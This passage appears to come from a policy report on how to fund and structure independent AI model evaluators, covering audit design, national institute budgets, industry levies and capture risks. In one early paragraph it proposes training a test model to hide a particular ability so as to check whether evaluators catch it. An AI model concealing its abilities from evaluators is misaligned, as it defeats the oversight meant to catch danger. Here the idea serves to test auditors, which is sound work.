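Back-checks are the hardest to copy, because a model's danger can't be measured the way particulates in smoke can. A second evaluator can repeat a test on the same version of the model. But if each evaluator wrote her own 200 tasks and the model's true score was about 62 per cent, chance alone could put their results nine points apart. A repeat test would expose invented results or a badly broken scorer, but not slight leniency. Nor could measuring again settle a disagreement about what the scores implied for public safety.

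Planting a known fault may work better. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever pays for monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI fund could train a test model to hide a particular ability, or slip altered records into a practice audit, and count how many evaluators notice. This would measure their skill as well as their honesty. Developers would have to cooperate, and evaluators who find planted faults might still miss unfamiliar ones.

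The accuracy bonus is the feature of the Gujarat scheme that funders of AI evaluation should be most cautious about copying. In Gujarat, it rewarded auditors for matching a physical measurement. For judgements about an AI model, it would reward evaluators for matching another evaluator's judgement, which could discourage someone who had correctly noticed a new danger from reporting it. A fund could avoid this problem by paying bonuses for finding planted faults.

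Better reports also may not change what developers do unless somebody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, and it kept its harshest penalties for those far over the limit. That probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up the most. If a developer's commitments are voluntary, even an evaluator paid from an independent pool has no such regulator to act on her reports. Anthropic's framework does propose an agency that could seek fines or block new models.

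Neither Anthropic's plan nor Koivula and Tlaie's includes random repeats of finished evaluations, the part of the package that Gujarat also left out. Gujarat's rate of one in five would be affordable for frontier audits. If ten developers each had two audits a year, four would be repeated, at a total cost of $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year at the lowest assurance level. University groups that don't compete for the original audits could do the repeats, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

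## Paying for evaluation out of a standing budget

The central pool that paid Gujarat's auditors held money that researchers had raised for a two-year trial. AI evaluators need funding for as long as companies keep releasing new models. One way to provide it is a standing budget line, which a government or another funder pays every year by default, so anyone who wants to stop the money has to make that decision openly. A grant ends unless somebody renews it, and the holder of a five-year grant can perhaps plan confidently for three years before staff start worrying about their jobs.

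Start-up funding pays for equipment and the first employees but doesn't guarantee money for later years. The British institute started with £100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. If it had spent all of that on processors and two years of salaries, it could have been left with no money to pay staff to use the processors.

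### Why a series of grants may not be enough

Supporters of standing budgets argue that because models change, evaluators have to repeat their tests and must keep their staff, software and access to models between tests. Project grants often end too soon, and money from a developer gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Supporters therefore want some of the money to come every year from taxes or a compulsory charge on developers.

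Some tests can be repeated without being rebuilt. The Institute for Progress, a US science and technology policy think tank, expects tests to "run for many years before needing major updates". That would allow a government to hire many engineers at first and later move them to other work. That lifespan seems optimistic for tests of what models can do, since a test stops being useful once every new model passes it. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests may last longer, though people will keep finding new ways around the refusals.

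Even a durable test costs money to run. The Institute for Progress notes that a model's results increasingly depend on the software around it, so evaluators have to try different setups to learn what the model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

Suppose a test of a pharmacy agent costs $300,000 to build, $20,000 each time somebody runs it and checks the results, and $30,000 a year to maintain. If the supplier updates the agent four times a year and the test is run on each update, running and maintaining it costs $110,000 a year. Over five years that comes to $550,000, nearly twice the cost of building the test. A one-year grant of $410,000 would cover building the test and the first year of running and maintaining it, but the other four years would need another $440,000 from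 somebody else.

If an evaluator hired contractors for each test to save money, every new team would have to find out why the test leaves out certain drugs and which of last year's failures came from a broken tool. Good records would shorten this work, but someone has to stay on to keep them. Regaining access is even harder, because a developer may take weeks to approve new people.

African evaluators usually rely on temporary funding. Adan and colleagues report that all twelve projects they studied ran on time-limited resources, such as research grants, free credits from developers or support that lasted only as long as a joint exercise. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities documented access to computing beyond its current study, so none could count on testing the next year's models. Adan and colleagues argue that more project grants would not solve this, because a grant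 can pay for an excellent evaluation but not for the team that would repeat it.

The finding shows how common temporary funding is but not how much harm it does, because the study had no comparison group of projects with standing budgets. It also drew on publications about individual research projects, most of which would have ended regardless of who funded them. Some resources presumably outlasted the projects, such as the computers owned by the universities behind SAfriSenti.

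Some evaluators, such as METR, can run on donations for years, but few raise nearly as much. Client fees can also be steady, but the Gujarat trial showed that they can badly distort reports when the client picks and pays the auditor.

There is a good case for recurring money to fund a core of tests that somebody must repeat and the people who know how to run them. The case is much weaker for inventing new methods, which is better suited to competitive grants because many of the ideas will fail. The evaluators need not be public employees. A ministry could use a standing budget to hire a university or non-profit on a renewable ten-year contract, with a fixed fee for each test and no right for the ministry to edit the results.

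### What governments spend

Britain comes closest to a standing budget for a large institute. DSIT (2025), the ministry that runs the institute, planned to give it £66 million in the financial year ending in March 2026, then £60 million a year until March 2030. The last four years total £240 million, which matches the figure Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in the ministry's settlement with the Treasury.

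This funding would buy less over time, although DSIT described it as money to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in the final year will be worth about £55 million in 2025 prices, a sixth less than the institute had at the start. An institute in that position would have to shrink or find savings while the models it tests become more complicated.

In October, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts this at about $161 million. The announcement followed months of growing concern over security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. If the institute spends the addition evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60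 million to £100 million a year.

The US centre has far less. The Institute for Progress puts the centre's operating budget at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan covers only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so a third of this budget was not recurring. Canada's institute began with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. In December 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million to set up its own institute.

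| Institute | Money | Rough value in US dollars | Type of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60 million a year, before the £120 million addition | $80 million a year | Spending plan to March 2030 |
| US | $10 million from Congress and about $5 million from a loan | $15 million a year | Annual vote and a temporary loan |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $7 million a year | Fixed sum |
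| Australia | A$29.9 million | $20 million in total | Sum to set up the institute |

These figures don't measure how much testing each country does. The British institute both tests models and funds outside research, and Canada does much of its research through existing organisations. A small institute can also produce good work. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants a much larger US centre, says the existing one has consistently produced rigorous evaluations despite its small budget.

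### Two estimates for the United States

The Institute for Progress estimated that the US centre would need up to $84 million a year to do all the work on preparing for advanced AI that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. The institute based this figure on conversations with evaluation organisations and a comparison of staff numbers with those of similar bodies.

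Of this, $24.6 million would pay for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and following AI progress, including in China. Another $10.2 million would pay for sharing findings, working with industry and representing the US in international standards bodies, and $3.5 million for bringing technical experts into government. The rest would cover managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. The estimate is based on a cost of about $350,000 per employee, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to include benefits and other costs.

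The Institute for Progress sets computing at only 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, which implies a little under $6 million a year. METR used about $400,000 of credits in its inquiry at OpenAI, so the whole sum would pay for around 14 inquiries of that size. If agents do more of the reading, the centre may need to spend less on people and much more on computing.

A cheaper version, at $26 million, would pay for basic tests for the most serious risks and baseline standards, but only limited contact with industry and other countries. The White House requested about that amount, $27 million, for fiscal year 2027. According to the Institute for Progress, officials prepared the request before the releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models with much stronger hacking abilities than their predecessors.

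The Federation of American Scientists proposed an even larger centre in 2025. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Its 80 to 150 technical staff would test models, research how to make AI reliable, and warn the president directly about emergencies. The centre would have its own computers, cut off from the internet and secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments.

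| | Institute for Progress, limited | Institute for Progress, full | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $26 million | Up to $84 million | $67 million to $155 million |
| Separate setup cost | None given | None given | $155 million to $275 million |
| Main work | Basic tests and standards | Frequent tests, standards, and analysis of foreign AI | Tests, safety research and emergency warnings |
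| Computing | 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs | 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs | Its own high-security cluster, plus time at national laboratories |

The secure computers explain much of the difference. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the centre needs them to examine a model's weights safely, since anyone who stole the weights could use the model without restrictions. The cluster could be modest, with 128 to 512 advanced processors, but the building and its defences would have to be substantial. Setup and operations together would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion over the first five years, compared with $420 million for the full version of the cheaper plan.

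Both organisations were arguing for a bigger centre, so neither had much reason to look for savings, and neither knows how many models the centre will have to test in 2030. The Institute for Progress also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That comparison is less useful than the cost estimates, because testing a model for hacking ability costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

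### A budget for a small national unit

Most countries don't need a centre on this scale. The following budget is for a unit that tests a few important models, keeps its software working and trains newcomers. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people at $200,000 each, including benefits | $4.0 million |
| Large tests | Six at $400,000 each for computing and outside specialists | $2.4 million |
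| Training | Ten places at $60,000 each | $0.6 million |
| Tool maintenance | Repairs to shared and in-house software | $0.6 million |
| Secure facilities and human comparisons | Protected rooms and machines, and people paid to attempt the same tasks as the models | $0.9 million |
| Total | | $8.5 million |

At $200,000 per person, the unit could attract good staff in many countries but would struggle to do so in San Francisco. If it had to pay the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress assumes, staff would cost $7 million and the total would rise to $11.5 million. Six tests, each taking five people three weeks, would use only about a tenth of the staff's working time. Staff would spend the rest designing new tests, supervising trainees, checking ordinary products such as hospital software, and being available when something goes wrong.

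Human comparisons, which show whether a model's score is impressive, are easy to leave out of a budget. Paying 60 biology graduates $50 an hour to spend ten hours each on a set of laboratory problems would cost $30,000, plus the time of the people who recruit them and mark their answers.

The $0.9 million would not come close to paying for the secure centre that the Federation of American Scientists envisions. To examine the weights of a leading model, the unit would have to work at the developer's offices or borrow a larger country's facilities, so it would be less independent in its most sensitive work than in the rest.

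If developers of advanced AI together earn $100 billion a year, a charge of 0.0085 per cent of their revenue would pay for the unit. A company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $850,000. The full US centre that the Institute for Progress describes would require a charge of 0.084 per cent.

The rate is low because the example spreads one country's costs over developers' worldwide revenue. If the country could charge only for sales made there, and those came to $1 billion, the rate would be 0.85 per cent, a hundred times as high. If 30 countries each charged 0.0085 per cent of worldwide revenue, developers would pay about 0.25 per cent in total. Small countries might do better to share a unit or pay for one from general taxes.

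### Annual votes and longer settlements

| Method | Who sets the amount | How long it is settled | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature | One year | Late or sudden changes |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry and the department | Usually three to five years | The department can move the money, and the period ends |
| Levy or supervisory fee | A law sets the formula, and an authority applies it | As long as the law lasts | Disputes over who should pay and how much |
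| Fee per evaluation | A law or an authority sets the price | As long as evaluations keep coming | Income rises and falls with the workload |

The US centre gets its money through an annual act that funds the Commerce Department and several other bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). MeriTalk reports that for fiscal year 2026, the White House wanted to cut the budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, by $325 million, while a House panel voted to raise it by nearly $123 million. A manager deciding that summer whether to hire a biologist would have had little idea which budget to plan for.

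The centre's funding also depends on how lawmakers word the budget. The official explanation of the 2026 act, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million.

The money can also arrive late. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but a draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is dated 12 November and marked for use in preparing for the committee's vote. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually funds agencies at about the previous year's level for a few months and bars them from starting new programmes. The centre could keep paying its staff but might have to wait until spring to expand. The committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion in total for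 NIST and no separate figure for the centre.

A permanent legal basis would help. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) pointed out that the centre was only temporary, and urged Congress to establish it by law with enough money and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to vote for the actual sum each year.

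Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20 million figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million instead. He then withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want a dispute over money to endanger the bill.

The administration can fund the centre without waiting for Congress. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70 per cent of it between projects. Other agencies could also pay the centre to run tests for them. These are good ways to get through a difficult year, but a director can withdraw reallocated money a year later.

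British departments can plan further ahead. The 2025 Spending Review fixed day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and capital budgets until 2029–30, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). In its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed the department's first multi-year budget since 2022 because it gives research bodies more security. The AI Security Institute could reasonably offer someone a three-year contract or agree to pay for a test's upkeep until 2030.

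DSIT, however, calls the figures in its plan a guide and says it will move money away from work that isn't delivering the expected results. That is sensible for research programmes, but it could hurt an evaluator, which may do its best work in a year when it finds nothing alarming. The Federation of American Scientists suggests authorising its proposed centre for five years, with an outside review after three. The reviewers could judge the centre on the quality of its tests rather than the number of dangers it found.

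### Three ways to charge companies

Companies already pay for public oversight in other industries. The PCAOB, which inspects company auditors in the US, gets most of its income from an annual support fee. Listed companies above a minimum size pay in proportion to their market value, and brokers pay a smaller share. The board's budget for 2025 was about $400 million. If the listed companies contributed $350 million and were together worth $60 trillion, they paid about $6 for every $1 million of market value.

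The PCAOB gets most of its money from the companies whose accounts are audited, not from the auditing firms it inspects, so a firm that gets a bad inspection can't punish the board by withholding its fee. An AI equivalent could charge businesses that buy advanced AI as well as those that build it. But thousands of customers would then have to report what they spend on AI, which seems excessive for raising $8.5 million.

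Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay the European Commission a fee to cover the cost of overseeing them. Each company's fee depends partly on its number of users and can't exceed 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income. In the first year, the Commission charged about €45 million in total.

Companies that make no profit therefore pay nothing, however many users they have. Meta complained that this left profitable companies with an unfair share of the bill. The same rule would work badly for AI, because a developer can spend billions on a dangerous model while reporting a loss. Meta and TikTok also challenged how the fee was calculated. In September 2025 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had set out the method in the wrong type of legal act, but the court let the fees stand while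 the Commission corrected the mistake.

An AI levy could reach unprofitable companies if it were based on revenue and research spending. Anthropic has suggested similar tests for deciding which developers should face safety obligations. Its proposal covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At 0.0085 per cent of revenue, a company just above the $500 million threshold would owe about $42,500. A company that spent $2 billion on research before selling anything would owe nothing, so the law would also need a minimum payment or a charge on research spending.

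Drug companies pay for individual reviews. In fiscal year 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.7 million to assess a new drug application that included clinical data, and an annual fee of about $442,000 for each approved prescription product covered by the scheme. User fees pay for around two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs and let it employ many more reviewers than it otherwise could.

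In return, the FDA agrees to performance goals, including deadlines for its decisions. It negotiates these goals with the industry every five years before Congress votes on them. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about promising AI developers a verdict within 30 days in exchange for a fee.

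A fee per evaluation would also make it hard to keep a permanent team. Suppose the small national unit charges $850,000 per evaluation and expects ten a year, enough to cover its $8.5 million budget. If developers release only six models that need testing, it will be $3.4 million short, equal to 17 of its 20 salaries. If they release 16, it won't have enough staff to test them all, despite the extra income. Developers could also save money by describing a major update as a minor one.

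Such a fee is best used for extra work that a company requests, such as a test that a hospital supplier wants outside the usual schedule. A levy or general taxes should pay for the people and tools that are needed whether or not companies request tests. The FDA's annual product fee works roughly this way, since it brings in money even when few companies apply for approval.

### Can politicians or industry capture the money?

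A government can cut an evaluator's budget after an embarrassing report, or keep funding the evaluator but steer it toward less embarrassing topics. The British institute's £240 million is part of a £2 billion package to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World. Ministers who want more hospitals and schools to use AI may not welcome evidence that the products are unreliable.

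A levy reduces this danger only partly. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, has to approve the PCAOB's budget and fee every year. A levy also doesn't stop legislators from abolishing the organisation it funds. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the Commission, though the Senate dropped this part.

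Annual votes can also protect an evaluator from a hostile government, as when the House panel rejected the White House's cuts to NIST. Dividing control therefore makes sense. For instance, the legislature could set a levy formula for five years while an independent board decides what to test. A reserve of six months' spending, which is $4.25 million for the small national unit, would let it finish its current tests and look for other money if a budget failed to pass. Privately funded evaluators such as METR are a further safeguard, because one minister can't close them all.

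Industry influence is a more serious objection to negotiated fees than to fees fixed by law. The FDA's experience suggests that companies will ask for faster reviews if they can bargain. An AI levy should therefore give the payers no say in deadlines, methods or the choice of evaluator. Even then, if one developer paid 40 per cent of the levy, a lawsuit or a decision to leave the country could leave a large shortfall in the budget. The government could promise to replace lost levy money from taxes for a year or two.

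Independent funding also doesn't prevent the conflicts of interest that arise when staff move to the firms they oversee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audits of US-listed companies, didn't depend on the accounting firm KPMG for money. Even so, board employees who had moved or hoped to move to KPMG gave it confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly over these leaks.

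Public bodies can also become dependent on developers in other ways. Alongside the institute's £120 million, HM Treasury announced £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits. This may be harmless, because evaluating those companies' models isn't the laboratory's purpose. But a testing institute with the same mix of support would need the developers' permission to do most of its work, even though it had a standing budget.

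### When money isn't the bottleneck

An evaluator can't use its budget to force a developer to share an unreleased model. According to the Institute for Progress, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. That agency is much larger than the AI centre, so a bigger evaluation budget might not have secured access.

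But some kinds of access cost money. A developer has good reason to refuse to hand over weights to an institute that can't protect them, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that a US centre without secure computers would be severely limited in what it could test. An institute with permanent staff is also easier to trust with secrets than one that hires new contractors for every project. Governments that require developers to give access should therefore also pay for the security.

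The better objection to a sudden increase in spending is the shortage of people. If several governments doubled their budgets next year, they would mostly compete for the same few biologists and lead evaluators, so salaries would rise and the number of tests might hardly change. Rules can also limit hiring. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the US centre may employ, according to Roll Call. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, because he thought the right number wasn't yet clear.

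Over a few years, though, money can produce more evaluators. The courses and fellowships that train them turn away most of their applicants, and many people won't leave a secure job for a post that ends in twelve months. The small national unit could start with eight experienced people and ten trainees, then hire four of the best trainees in each of the next three years to reach a staff of 20. It would spend less than $8.5 million at first and could put the difference into secure facilities or its reserve. This plan wouldn't work with a one-year grant, because the money would run out just as the first trainees became useful.
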